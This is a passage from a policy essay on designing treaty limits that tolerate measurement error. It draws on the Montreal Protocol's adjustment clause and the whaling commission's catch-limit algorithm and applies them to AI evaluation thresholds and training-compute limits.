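The table shows forecasts of how much ozone would eventually be lost if CFC emissions continued at roughly 1970s rates. The first column of figures comes from panels of the US National Academy of Sciences, and the second from a model at the Livermore laboratory, whose staff repeated the same calculation with each year's understanding of the chemistry.

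| Year | Academy panels | Livermore model |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | | 14% |
| 1976 | 7.5% | |
| 1977 | | 7% |
| 1979 | 16.5% | 19% |
| 1981 | | 5% |
| 1984 | 2 to 4% | 4% |
| 1985 | | 7% |

The Academy's estimate thus fell by a factor of between four and eight in five years. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported that the 1979 panel expected half of the 16.5% loss within thirty years, while a British government report from about the same time described such estimates as of doubtful significance. An international assessment in 1981 gave a loss of 5 to 9%, and the headline of *Ozone Depletion* (Science News, April 1982) included the words "Estimates Halved". By 1985 some calculations no longer showed a loss. The Livermore modellers got a 0.2% gain in ozone when they raised chlorine to about six times its level in an atmosphere without CFCs but also doubled methane and carbon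 dioxide and increased nitrous oxide by a fifth.

Stolarski and Douglass, whose work Johnston and colleagues describe, estimated the uncertainty in predicted ozone loss by running a NASA model 329 times, each time drawing the reaction rates at random from within their measured uncertainty. The average loss was 6.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points, so almost no loss was compatible with the chemistry. They then discarded every run that disagreed with measurements of three gases at an altitude of 25 km. The remaining 125 runs gave an average loss of 3.0%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

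This range covered errors in the reactions that the model included. Johnston and colleagues warned that a model might also omit reactions "because no one has thought of them yet", and one such omission proved decisive. In May 1985 British scientists reported that early-spring ozone over their station at Halley Bay in Antarctica was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. Researchers later found that chlorine compounds react on the surfaces of cloud particles in the very cold polar air, which frees far more active chlorine than reactions between gases do. The loss does not directly contradict the forecasts in the table, because it was seasonal and local and they are for the whole globe after many decades, but no model had predicted anything like it.

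Earlier measurements had shown signs of the ozone hole. The World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) chronology of ozone research lists an unusually low reading in October 1982 at Syowa, a Japanese station in Antarctica. According to the WMO, scientists first heard of the reading at a conference and recognised what it meant only the following year. Satellites had also passed over the hole. NASA's software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units as suspect (a normal value is around 300) but kept them, and NASA scientists were already examining them when the British paper appeared. Benedick (2005) therefore overstated the fault, at least on the American side, when he told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that American and Japanese satellite computers automatically rejected readings so far below what the models predicted. The models did delay the discovery, though, because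 their results had shaped scientists' idea of a plausible reading.

When negotiators met in 1987, therefore, the forecast of ozone loss had recently fallen and then partly risen again, and they could not explain the ozone hole. Thirty years of measurements showed no statistically meaningful loss over the middle latitudes. According to Benedick, the available measurements of ultraviolet radiation at the ground showed a decrease, and most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes. Still, the hole must have made delay look more dangerous to politicians, so governments did not act on theory alone.

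### How the parties can change the treaty

Article 6 of the treaty requires the parties to assess their controls at least every four years, starting in 1990. At least a year before each assessment, they convene panels of experts, who report on the state of the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its cost.

A second provision deals with errors in the values the treaty uses for measurement. Each chemical has an "ozone-depleting potential", which is its effect on ozone per tonne compared with that of CFC-11. A country adds up its chemicals after weighting them by these values:

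calculated level = sum of (tonnes of each chemical × its potential).

A tonne of CFC-113, with a potential of 0.8, counts as 0.8 tonnes, and a tonne of halon-1301 counts as 10. A note in the treaty describes the values as estimates based on existing knowledge that the parties will review and revise periodically. In 1987 the value for one of the halons was still listed as "to be determined".

Article 2, paragraph 9 of the *Montreal Protocol* contains the adjustment clause, which lets the parties change limits or values by a vote, without a new ratification. Based on the expert assessments, the parties may change the ozone-depleting potentials or decide on further adjustments and reductions for chemicals the treaty already controls. The secretariat must circulate a proposal six months before the meeting. The parties must first try to reach consensus, and if they fail, they may decide by a two-thirds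 majority. In 1987 that majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption. Since a later amendment, it has had to include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.

The result binds countries that voted against it. *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, a later set of revisions, quotes the rule that such decisions "shall be binding on all Parties" and normally take effect six months after the depositary circulates them. Governments seldom accept such a rule in a treaty. In practice the parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus, but a country that knows it can be outvoted has more reason to compromise.

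The clause does not cover chemicals outside the treaty. To add one, the parties must adopt an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 2016 they agreed on the Kigali Amendment to reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which industry had adopted in place of CFCs and which do little harm to ozone but strongly warm the climate. Ten years later, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

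### The CFC limit from 1987 to 1996

Countries used the procedure twice in five years to revise the limit on CFCs. The figures below are the limits for industrialized countries, as a share of each country's 1986 use. Developing countries had about ten more years to comply.

| Agreed | Main steps | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | 100% from mid-1989, 80% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 | January 1989 |
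| London, June 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 | March 1991 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 | September 1993 |

The scientific reason for the first change emerged about two weeks after the signing, when an expedition to Antarctica announced preliminary results that showed high levels of chlorine and the deepest seasonal ozone loss yet. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also declined by small but significant amounts over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere between 1969 and 1986, and that CFCs and halons were responsible for the hole.

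These findings made a 50% cut inadequate. Benedick explains that chlorine over Antarctica had risen from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to 2 without any visible effect, but then the ozone began to collapse every spring. By 1988 the level was about 3 and still rising. If governments stabilized it there, the hole would be permanent. To bring it down to 2, they had to end nearly all CFC production, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades.

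The parties adopted the *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* in London on June 29, 1990. The adjustments entered into force just over eight months later, on March 7, 1991, without new ratifications. The Copenhagen changes took about ten months, and the *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records that they too bound all the parties. Smaller corrections followed the same procedure. Among other changes, the 1995 *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* replaced "three point one" with "two point eight" in the formula for the limit on hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which served as temporary substitutes.

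The parties have made much less use of their power to revise the ozone-depleting potentials. Recent assessments put that of halon-1301 at 15 or more, but the treaty still counts it as 10. The error has done little harm, because the potentials don't matter once a limit is zero, and before that much of the error cancels out, since each country's limit is a share of its own past use. Suppose a country used 1,000 tonnes of CFC-113 in 1986 and no other CFC. At a potential of 0.8, its baseline is 800, so a limit of half the baseline is 400, which allows 500 tonnes. If scientists raise the potential to 1.0 and the country recalculates both years, the baseline becomes 1,000 and the limit 500, which still allows 500 tonnes. The new value affects only countries that have changed their mixture of chemicals. The American proposal of 1960 to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75 set the limit at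 a fixed magnitude rather than a share of past testing, so an error in converting magnitude to yield would have directly affected how large a test each side could conduct.

### Emissions the treaty did not expect

By 2010 the phase-out of CFCs covered developing countries as well. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only half as fast as before 2012. It calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter, although countries were reporting almost no production. The parties asked their expert panels to investigate. In 2019 another group used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers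 and users, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the rise.

The adjustment clause played no part in this, since the limit was already zero. Scientists found the violation because they could measure the gas in the air independently of government reports. They could locate only part of it because few stations were near enough to the sources. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, delegates at the parties' November 2026 meeting in Kigali discussed a gap between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, an especially potent greenhouse gas. They encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily and asked for more analysis, but could not agree on how to set up monitoring stations in regions that still lack them.

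Another mistaken estimate has lasted much longer because it isn't among the numbers the parties can adjust. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up as raw material, or feedstock, for other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that the exemption was based on the assumption that only 0.5% of production would leak and that production would decline. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), the researchers found that feedstock use instead grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% now escapes. At current rates, this could delay the recovery of the ozone layer in the middle latitudes by seven years (range six to eleven). The parties can lower a limit by a vote, but the exemption is part of the treaty's definition of production, and changing a definition takes an amendment that each country must ratify. An adjustment clause therefore protects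 an agreement only against errors in the quantities its drafters thought to list.

The newest review of the science, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), already has an executive summary, and the full report is due at the end of the year. Under NOAA's published schedule, journals had to accept every cited paper by June 1, 2026, before a panel review in Geneva in July. A deadline like this settles which new results count before anyone knows whom they will favour. According to WMO, scientists in the previous assessment, from 2022, expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

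The four-year cycle also keeps the parties from reacting to a single bad reading, which may not mean that the treaty is failing. The Antarctic ozone hole of 2026 was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, but NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over the continent. If ozone-destroying chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak, the hole could have been one to two million square miles larger.

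### If the danger had turned out smaller

Nearly every important revision to the ozone science since 1987 has supported stricter limits. The ozone treaty is therefore good evidence that an adjustment clause can tighten an agreement, but it provides little direct evidence of whether such a clause could keep countries in an agreement after the danger turns out to be smaller than thought. Revisions to the science behind the test ban went in both directions.

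The best evidence on this point comes from before the treaty, when the forecasts fell. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and in 1980 its Environmental Protection Agency proposed wider limits. As the forecasts fell, the agency let the proposal lapse, and DuPont, the largest producer, stopped most of its research on substitutes. The spray-can ban stayed in force, but it had come to cost little to obey. Benedick notes that American consumers had abandoned the sprays even before the government acted, so by the early 1980s hardly anyone stood to gain from repealing the ban.

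The 1987 treaty would probably have followed the same pattern. In its first years, before companies had built new factories, governments might well have cancelled the later cuts in response to a forecast of 2%. By the mid-1990s producers had invested in substitutes and wanted customers to buy them, so relaxing the cuts would have hurt the companies that had complied.

The voting rules also favoured strictness. The 50% cut of 1998 was to apply automatically unless two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. A stricter limit also needed two-thirds of the parties, but they had to represent only half of consumption. Countries with just over a third of consumption could therefore stop the others from cancelling the cut, even if new science made it look unnecessary. Such a rule gives investors confidence that the limits will last, but it also makes leaving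 the treaty the main option for a country that no longer believes in the danger.

Other advantages of the ozone negotiators would be hard to reproduce. With few producers, opposition was easy to organize but also easy to end. European industry was so close to its governments that American negotiators once saw an official European Community instruction on the letterhead of the French company Atochem. But days after the panel's report of March 1988, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, and its competitors faced a market that was about to disappear. The American chemical manufacturers' association also took over funding for the scientists who were finding ozone losses in Antarctica when the British government stopped, because its members wanted the uncertainty resolved so that they could plan.

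Like CFCs, frontier AI has few producers, but a substitute is harder to imagine. A refrigerator works with another coolant, but a company or government that gives up a more capable model may lose something it values for every year it goes without. The temptation to seize on a lower estimate of the danger would therefore not fade as it did with CFCs.

The ozone and seismic revisions also differed in how they affected rivals. Revisions based on new ozone data required the same percentage cut from every industrialized country and gave none of them a military advantage. Accepting the new seismic data in 1959 would have brought many more foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union, so the Soviet delegation had good reason to ask who would decide on the next revision. With three nuclear powers, a two-thirds vote would have let the United States and Britain outvote the Soviet Union every time. The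 Soviet government therefore wanted a veto, but a veto turns each revision into a new negotiation. An AI agreement between the United States and China would face this problem most directly, because two parties cannot settle a disagreement by majority vote.

### Who can adjust the rules on AI

Among AI laws, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to the ozone treaty's clause. Article 51 directs the European Commission to amend the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators. Its decision takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where the member governments sit, objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by another three months. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified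 majority. The Act grants the Commission this power for five years from August 2024. The power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal, and either can revoke it at any time.

The Commission could raise the computing threshold if experience showed that it covered too many harmless models, or lower it if smaller models became dangerous. Some of its other powers under the Act allow changes in only one direction. When it changes the conditions that exempt a system on the high-risk list from the stricter rules, for example, it may not reduce the overall level of protection.

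The Commission can do this because the member states accepted a common lawmaker long before they regulated AI, and the companies that must comply have no vote. Its power also does not cover the most important measurements. It can change which models a developer must evaluate by changing the computing threshold, but under the code of practice the developer still chooses the score at which a risk becomes unacceptable. If scientists discredited a test of biological capability, changing the threshold would not correct the test's results.

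American law offers weaker versions. California's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions each year, but the legislature has to enact them. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had gone further by telling the Secretary of Commerce to define, and regularly update, the technical conditions under which developers had to report on their models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending that power. Any adjustment clause carries the same risk if one official can remove its legal basis.

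Companies can revise their own thresholds quickly, but rivals cannot rely on limits that a company may change alone. A treaty clause modelled on the ozone treaty would give rivals more assurance but would be much slower. Changes require six months' notice and take effect after a further six months, so a revision takes at least a year. In practice, three years passed between the panel's report of March 1988 and the entry into force of the first stricter limit. That was tolerable for a danger that builds up over decades, but AI models change much faster. Anthropic published system cards for three successive Mythos models between June and November 2026. To keep up, the parties to an AI treaty would have to delegate revisions to a small body that could act within weeks. The ozone treaty offers no precedent for that, because its parties reserved every such decision for their own meetings.

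## The view that limits should be designed to tolerate measurement error

The parties to the ozone treaty can correct a limit by voting, but only after scientists have found the error and enough governments agree to act on it. A third group prefers rules that need less correction. They assume the estimates are wrong, list the plausible errors, and look for a rule that gives acceptable results for all of them. If the best estimate turns out to be right, such a rule will usually do worse than one designed for that estimate alone.

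Fisheries scientists have developed this idea furthest. J. G. Cooke describes their method in *Improvement of fishery-management advice through simulation testing of harvest algorithms*. A computer simulates a fishery and generates yearly data with random errors, and the rule being tested uses those data to set the next catch limit. The designers score the rule on how well it conserves the fish, how much catch it allows and how steady the limits are, and they revise it until it works well enough despite the errors. Cooke's example is a rule he devised for the International Whaling Commission (IWC).

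### Quotas that depended on unknown numbers

The Commission set its early Antarctic limits in "blue whale units". One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, roughly in proportion to the oil they yielded. A single total covered all the species, so whalers could rely mainly on the more common ones and still kill every blue whale they met. The Commission did not know the size or growth of each population, which it needed to set a safe total. In 1960 it turned to three scientists with no official ties to the whaling countries. They recommended quotas so far below the existing ones that the whaling countries argued over them for years.

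A procedure adopted in 1974 treated each whale stock separately. It assumed that a stock gives its largest sustainable yield at about 60% of its original size. Whaling was banned on any stock more than a tenth below that level, or under 54% of its original size. Applying the procedure required a stock's original size, present size and sustainable yield, but scientists could seldom estimate all three well enough to agree on a limit. The IWC (1998) later wrote that it had recognised these rules as deficient in several respects.

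In 1982 the Commission voted to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. The IWC's *The 'moratorium'* gives two of the reasons: uncertainty about the information the 1974 procedure required, and disagreement about whether whaling was acceptable at all. The Commission also promised a review by 1990 that would consider other limits. Its Scientific Committee spent more than eight years developing the Revised Management Procedure to replace the 1974 one, this time starting from the data it had or was likely to get.

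### How the revised procedure sets a limit

The procedure uses the number of whales caught each year and the counts from sighting surveys, along with the statistical error of each count. Huseby and Aldrin (2006), in *Updated documentation of a Fortran 77 subroutine implementing the catch limit algorithm*, set out the calculation. It starts from a simple model of the population:

P(t+1) = P(t) − C(t) + 1.4184 μ P(t) [1 − (P(t)/P(0))²]

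Here P(t) is the number of whales in year t, C(t) the catch, P(0) the original population and μ the stock's productivity. The last term is natural growth, which falls to zero as the stock returns to its original size.

Nobody knows the productivity, the present population as a fraction D of the original, or the bias of the surveys. The algorithm therefore covers every combination within wide bounds. Productivity can be anything from 0 to 0.05, D can be anything from 0 to 1, and survey estimates can be anywhere from near zero to two-thirds above the true number of whales. The algorithm gives these combinations equal weight at first, then more weight to those that fit the counts. But it multiplies the variance of the counts by 16, so they affect the result far less than they would in an ordinary statistical analysis. A survey with a standard error of 10% is treated as if the error were 40%.

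For each combination, the algorithm works out the limit that would be right if that combination were true:

L = 0 if D is 0.54 or less

L = 3μ(D − 0.54)P if D is greater than 0.54

The final step is to rank these limits from lowest to highest, add up their weights in that order, and take the limit at which the sum reaches about 41% of the total. The limit is zero if combinations in which the stock is below 54% of its original size carry at least 41% of the weight.

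Under a separate rule, the limit shrinks in steps to zero if too many years pass without a new survey. A whaling country that wants to continue therefore has to keep counting whales, whereas under most agreements a party that benefits from a generous limit has good reason not to measure too carefully.

A less precise count lowers the limit, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a stock originally had 10,000 whales, μ is 0.02 and surveys are unbiased. A new survey counts 7,000. If the count were exact, D would be 0.7 and the limit would be 3 × 0.02 × 0.16 × 7,000, or 67 whales. If the count has an error, the algorithm assigns weight to every population size from zero to 10,000. Because the stock cannot exceed 10,000, a larger error spreads the weight mostly toward smaller populations.

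| Standard error of the count | Population at the 41st percentile | Limit | Limit at the 52nd percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,000 | 67 | 67 |
| 10% | 6,525 | 44 | 73 |
| 20% | 5,760 | 12 | 45 |
| 30% | 5,260 | 0 | 28 |

The survey found 7,000 whales in every row of the table, but the limit falls from 67 to zero. Real surveys are often less precise than those in the table. In *Report of a Panel Appointed to Review a Proposed Revision*, Walloe, Butterworth and colleagues discuss a count of 15,621 minke whales in the Sea of Okhotsk with a 95% range of 7,106 to 34,340.

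The last column uses the percentile that Norway has chosen for its minke whaling. Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder (2006) warn in *Simulation trials for a re-tuned Catch Limit Algorithm* that any percentile above the median is "conceptually problematic", because greater uncertainty can raise the limit. In the example, a 10% error raises the limit from 67 to 73. Whether better data lead to a higher limit therefore depends on the choice of percentile, which few diplomats would notice.

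### Three centuries of simulated whaling

Before choosing Cooke's algorithm in 1991, the Scientific Committee tested several candidates in 100-year simulations of whale populations. Aldrin and colleagues later reran many of these trials with 300 simulated years. Each trial starts with an imaginary stock whose true size is set in the simulation but not given to the algorithm. The computer generates a survey with random error, usually every five years, and the algorithm sets a catch limit. The simulated whalers take exactly that number, the stock breeds, and the cycle repeats. Aldrin's team ran each scenario 100 or 400 times with different random errors.

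The scenarios varied the starting population from nearly untouched to 30% of its original size (5% in one case), and the sustainable yield from 1% to 4% a year. In other scenarios, surveys counted 50% too many whales or 50% too few, or took place only every ten years. In still others, the recorded catches from before the start were half the true ones, a disaster halved the stock every fifty years on average, or the number of whales the ocean could support doubled or halved over a century.

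The researchers judged the results by the final population, the lowest population along the way, the average catch and how much the catch varied from year to year. For each population measure, they reported both the typical result and roughly the fifth-worst in a hundred, because a rule that works on average can still ruin a stock through bad luck.

The Committee had let governments choose how cautious to be, offering settings that would leave a slow-breeding stock at 60%, 66% or 72% of its original size after a century. Over 300 years the difference almost disappeared, with the stock at 73%, 74% and 76%, because baleen whales breed so slowly that the populations were still recovering when the original trials ended.

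The trials also showed that this tolerance has limits. Aldrin and colleagues tested a much looser version, raising the multiplier in the formula from 3 to about 9.3. They thought it might push populations too low in several scenarios, including all three in which surveys counted too many whales and one in which the old records showed only half the true catch. Counting too few whales is safer because it mainly reduces the whalers' catch.

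The procedure gives up a considerable amount of catch even when the population estimates are unbiased. When Japan applied it in 2019, it calculated limits of 180 minke whales from an estimated 20,513 and 174 sei whales from an estimated 34,718 (Japan's RMP Team's *Catch limits for western North Pacific sei, Bryde's and common minke whales*). Both limits are below 1% of the estimated population, even though Japan had chosen the least cautious of the three settings.

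### The falsified Soviet records

In 1993 Alexei Yablokov, an adviser to Boris Yeltsin, revealed to the American biologist Robert Brownell that the Soviet Union had under-reported its whale catches. According to NOAA Fisheries, Brownell enlisted former Soviet whale biologists to reconstruct the true figures. Over forty years in the Antarctic, Soviet fleets killed at least 338,336 whales but reported 185,778. In the North Pacific they killed at least 190,183 between 1948 and 1979 and reported 169,638, according to *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific*. They over-reported some species there to disguise illegal catches of others.

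Soviet inspectors sailed with the whaling fleets but mainly helped them meet production targets. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* reports that crews distracted foreign observers with staged celebrations and vodka, and that Japanese observers sometimes let a crew record three undersized whales as two legal ones.

False catch records can distort the limits because the procedure estimates the original population partly from past catches. Suppose 6,000 whales remain and the records show 4,000 killed. Ignoring births and natural deaths, the stock appears to have begun at 10,000 and to be at 60% of its original size, so some whaling is allowed. If whalers actually killed 8,000, the stock began at 14,000 and is now at 43%, and the limit should be zero.

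The Committee had planned for this kind of error before it knew how bad the records were. Its trial assumed that reports covered half the true catch, which was close to the 55% that the Antarctic reports turned out to cover. But the errors were much larger for some species. Soviet fleets killed more than 48,000 humpbacks in the Southern Hemisphere and reported fewer than 3,000. A trial that assumed half the catch was reported could not show how the algorithm would behave with records that incomplete.

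A more serious gap is that the trials covered only lies about past catches and assumed that whalers would always obey the limits the algorithm sets. If a fleet kept taking nearly twice its limit, as the Soviet fleets' record suggests it might, later surveys would eventually reveal the decline, because they do not depend on the whalers' reports. But with errors as large as those in the minke count, the decline could take decades to detect. Limits that tolerate measurement error therefore still need inspection, and the Commission decided not to apply the procedure without an inspection and observation scheme.

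### Accepted but never used

The Commission adopted the procedure in 1994 but has never used it to allow commercial whaling. The IWC (1999) reported that it had "accepted and endorsed" the procedure, but catch limits stayed at zero while a working group negotiated the inspection scheme. Governments argued about how many ships should carry observers, who would pay for them, whether to keep a DNA register of dead whales, and whether agreeing on a scheme would oblige them to lift the moratorium. In 2005 Japan proposed a complete scheme that would have lifted the moratorium. The proposal needed a three-quarters majority, but 23 governments voted in favour and 29 against. A year later the working group declared an impasse. The Commission tried to reach a broader compromise in 2010, and the IWC (2010) named catch limits and international trade as the hardest points.

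Some objections to the inspection scheme were technical, but better technical work would not have won over everyone who raised them. According to the UK Government's *The International Whaling Commission*, Britain opposes all whaling except limited hunting by aboriginal peoples, so it has no reason to care whether a limit of 180 whales is safe.

Countries outside the Commission's control did adopt the procedure. Norway, which was not bound by the moratorium because it had formally objected, uses the procedure to set its minke limits. Japan left the Commission in 2019 and does the same in its own waters, and its Fisheries Agency has since extended the method to fin whales. Both countries use the 60% setting.

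Japan's experience shows that a tolerant rule moves the dispute from the estimate to the list of plausible errors. The Japanese scientists tested their limits only against hypotheses they considered reasonably supported by data, and set aside some that the Commission's scientists had included. In 2021 they compared five ways of handling a second, more depleted minke stock that mixes with the main one, which gave limits of between 110 and 167 whales. The scientists chose 167, saying it passed the trials and allowed the largest catch. The review panel accepted it because other safeguards protected the weaker stock, including a ban on whaling within ten nautical miles of Japan's east coast. Only a few specialists can follow a dispute of this kind, and Walloe and colleagues also record that panel members found the trials "very complicated and consequently difficult to follow".

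Rules of this kind have done better where governments agree on the purpose. ICCAT (2023), the commission that manages Atlantic tuna, adopted one for bluefin after often struggling to agree on catches from its scientists' advice. A later proposal for swordfish, from ICCAT (2024), would require governments to adopt the catch the rule produces unless the scientists find "exceptional circumstances", presumably conditions that the simulations did not cover. The whaling commission uses similar algorithms for aboriginal hunting, which nearly all its members accept. Under the IWC's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*, limits for these hunts can be renewed every six years from 2026 where scientists have developed a suitable algorithm. In both cases governments want the fishing or hunting to continue and argue only over how many animals can be taken, whereas the whaling commission's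 members disagree about whether any commercial whaling should ever be allowed.

### What an equivalent for AI would need

Designers of an error-tolerant rule for AI could work with inaccurate evaluations, but they would have to know how far a test score can fall below a model's real ability, how often this happens, and whether different tests tend to fail together. They could then simulate models of known ability, generate scores with these errors, and count how often a proposed threshold would clear a dangerous model or restrict a harmless one.

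Recent work on AI thresholds describes some of these errors without giving their size. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) holds that evaluations can measure when a model reaches a threshold if testers do enough to elicit its abilities. The result then depends on good elicitation, whereas a whaling scientist would assume that elicitation falls short and estimate by how much. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises making thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. That would prevent many disputes, but evaluators who agree may share a bias, as Soviet and Western scientists did in 1958 when both relied on a single explosion.

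*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) comes closest to an error model. It proposes using Bayesian networks to make decisions about cyberattacks. Such a network links uncertain quantities, such as an attacker's skill and a model's ability, through the probability of each given the others. The paper points out that companies often don't specify whether they are testing what a model can do for a novice or for an expert, and that they may underestimate the risk by leaving experts out. A network could include both this cause of error and its direction, but somebody would still have to measure the probabilities.

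The European Union's code of practice comes closer to a rule, because it requires a safety margin that allows for poor elicitation and for the accuracy of similar past assessments. But each developer decides the size of the margin. Some company policies have postponed even setting a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic policy that, for some capabilities, promised continuing assessment "instead of prespecifying particular thresholds and safeguards today". Waiting is sensible for a company that expects to learn more, but rivals who distrust each other want to know in advance what a given result will lead to.

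One way to measure the error would be to retest older models with newer methods and record how much their scores rise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agreement restricts models that can score 0.80 on some test, and that retesting raises a model's score by more than 0.12 in one case out of ten. A party that accepts a one in ten chance of missing a dangerous model would then restrict models that score 0.68 or higher. If hurried testing led to larger revisions, the threshold would be lower still, which would give developers a reason to test more carefully. But retests reveal only the errors that someone has since learned to correct. The ozone simulations had the same problem, because they left out the reactions on polar clouds.

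Negotiators could borrow the whaling procedure's treatment of missing data even without an error model. An agreement could require tighter precautions when a test becomes too easy to be informative and nobody has replaced it. When Anthropic had doubts about Mythos 5.1, it chose caution on the lower weapons threshold but not on manipulation. A general rule would remove that discretion and give developers a reason to fund new tests early. But AI tests stop being informative so quickly that the precautions might stay at their tightest most of the time, and companies would press for tests that are hard to fail.

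The whaling procedure also depends on having time to correct mistakes. If a catch limit is too high, the stock shrinks slowly, and regulators can use later surveys to lower the limit before the damage is severe. Similarly, a developer that serves a model from its own computers can add safeguards or withdraw the model when a better test shows that it is dangerous. Once the developer publishes the model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, so the initial margin has to cover every error that later tests might reveal.

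## The view that agreements should limit something easier to measure than capability

A rule that tolerates errors in AI evaluations still relies on a capability score, so the parties have to agree on how wrong the score might be. A fourth group would leave such scores out of the agreement and instead limit a quantity that outsiders can count or recompute even if they disagree about what a model can do. American negotiators proposed something similar in 1960, a limit on the seismic magnitude of underground nuclear tests, because they could not measure yield directly. The main candidates for AI are the computation used to train a model, the model's pretraining loss, and the computation a company uses for research.

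### Training compute

From a few physical facts, an inspector can estimate how many arithmetic operations went into training a model:

operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

The table shows how many chips a developer would need to reach each of three limits in 100 days, according to this formula. The figures are for chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, running at 40% of that speed.

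| Operations | Where the limit appears | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | Laws of California and New York | 29,000 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 2,900 |
| 10^24 | Draft treaty of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 290 |

A building with 29,000 such chips draws tens of megawatts and is hard to hide, while 290 chips would fit in one room. Inspectors would still need the developer's records for an exact count. If the chips in the first row ran at 50% of their top speed, the total would be 1.25 × 10^26. Chips also run faster on less precise numbers, so the same chips can produce very different totals over the same 100 days. But the parties could settle these questions by examining logs, without judging how dangerous the model is.

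The American and European laws use compute thresholds to decide which models or developers have duties, but they allow training above those thresholds. A November 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of an existing model above 10^23. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations and accept monitoring. The draft also covers any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100 chips. Sixteen such chips would need about two years at top speed to reach 10^24 operations, so a group using a cluster too small to be covered could not quickly exceed the training limit.

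### Which operations count

During pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Most developers then train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good results. A threshold that covered only pretraining would miss a growing share of the training.

The EU and US state laws both count computation beyond pretraining. The EU's AI Act refers to the cumulative computation used for training, and its recitals include fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data in that total. California's SB 53 and New York's law count the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer later applies.

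On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these include models that advanced the frontier. Anthropic later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to the forum user backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026), so its count appears to cover the same stages as California's.

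Such models are not "frontier models" under the Californian and New York definitions, so they are exempt from the duties that apply to each new frontier model. The company can still be a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, at least one larger model. Kaplan's statement does not rule this out, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks it is consistent with the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. The statement therefore implies that many of Anthropic's models are exempt from the per-model duties, but the company is probably still covered by the laws.

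The European threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, so most of these models probably exceed it. Anthropic added that many of its models used considerably less than 10^26 operations, but a model would have to use less than 10^25 to avoid being presumed to pose systemic risk. Even then, the European Commission could designate it as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users.

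The laws also differ in how they treat a model trained on the output of a larger one. A smaller model trained this way can perform nearly as well as the larger model. European law counts the computation used to produce synthetic data, whereas California's definition does not mention it. A small model could stay below the Californian threshold because much of the computation behind its performance went into training the larger model.

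backslashN considers Anthropic's disclosure bad news for treaties that rely on verifying compute. One proposal, known as Plan A, would make advances in training methods public on the assumption that only monitored data centres had enough chips to exploit them. If a dangerous model needs fewer chips than its designers thought, an unmonitored group could use the published methods sooner.

Nesov replies that this depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities need. Suppose that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods developed in 2026 have made training three times as efficient. A developer would still need 10^26 operations to match Fable 5, or about 29,000 chips running for 100 days by the calculation in the table. Inspectors could probably find that many chips. After another tenfold gain in efficiency, they would have to look for 2,900.

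### Pretraining loss as a shared limit

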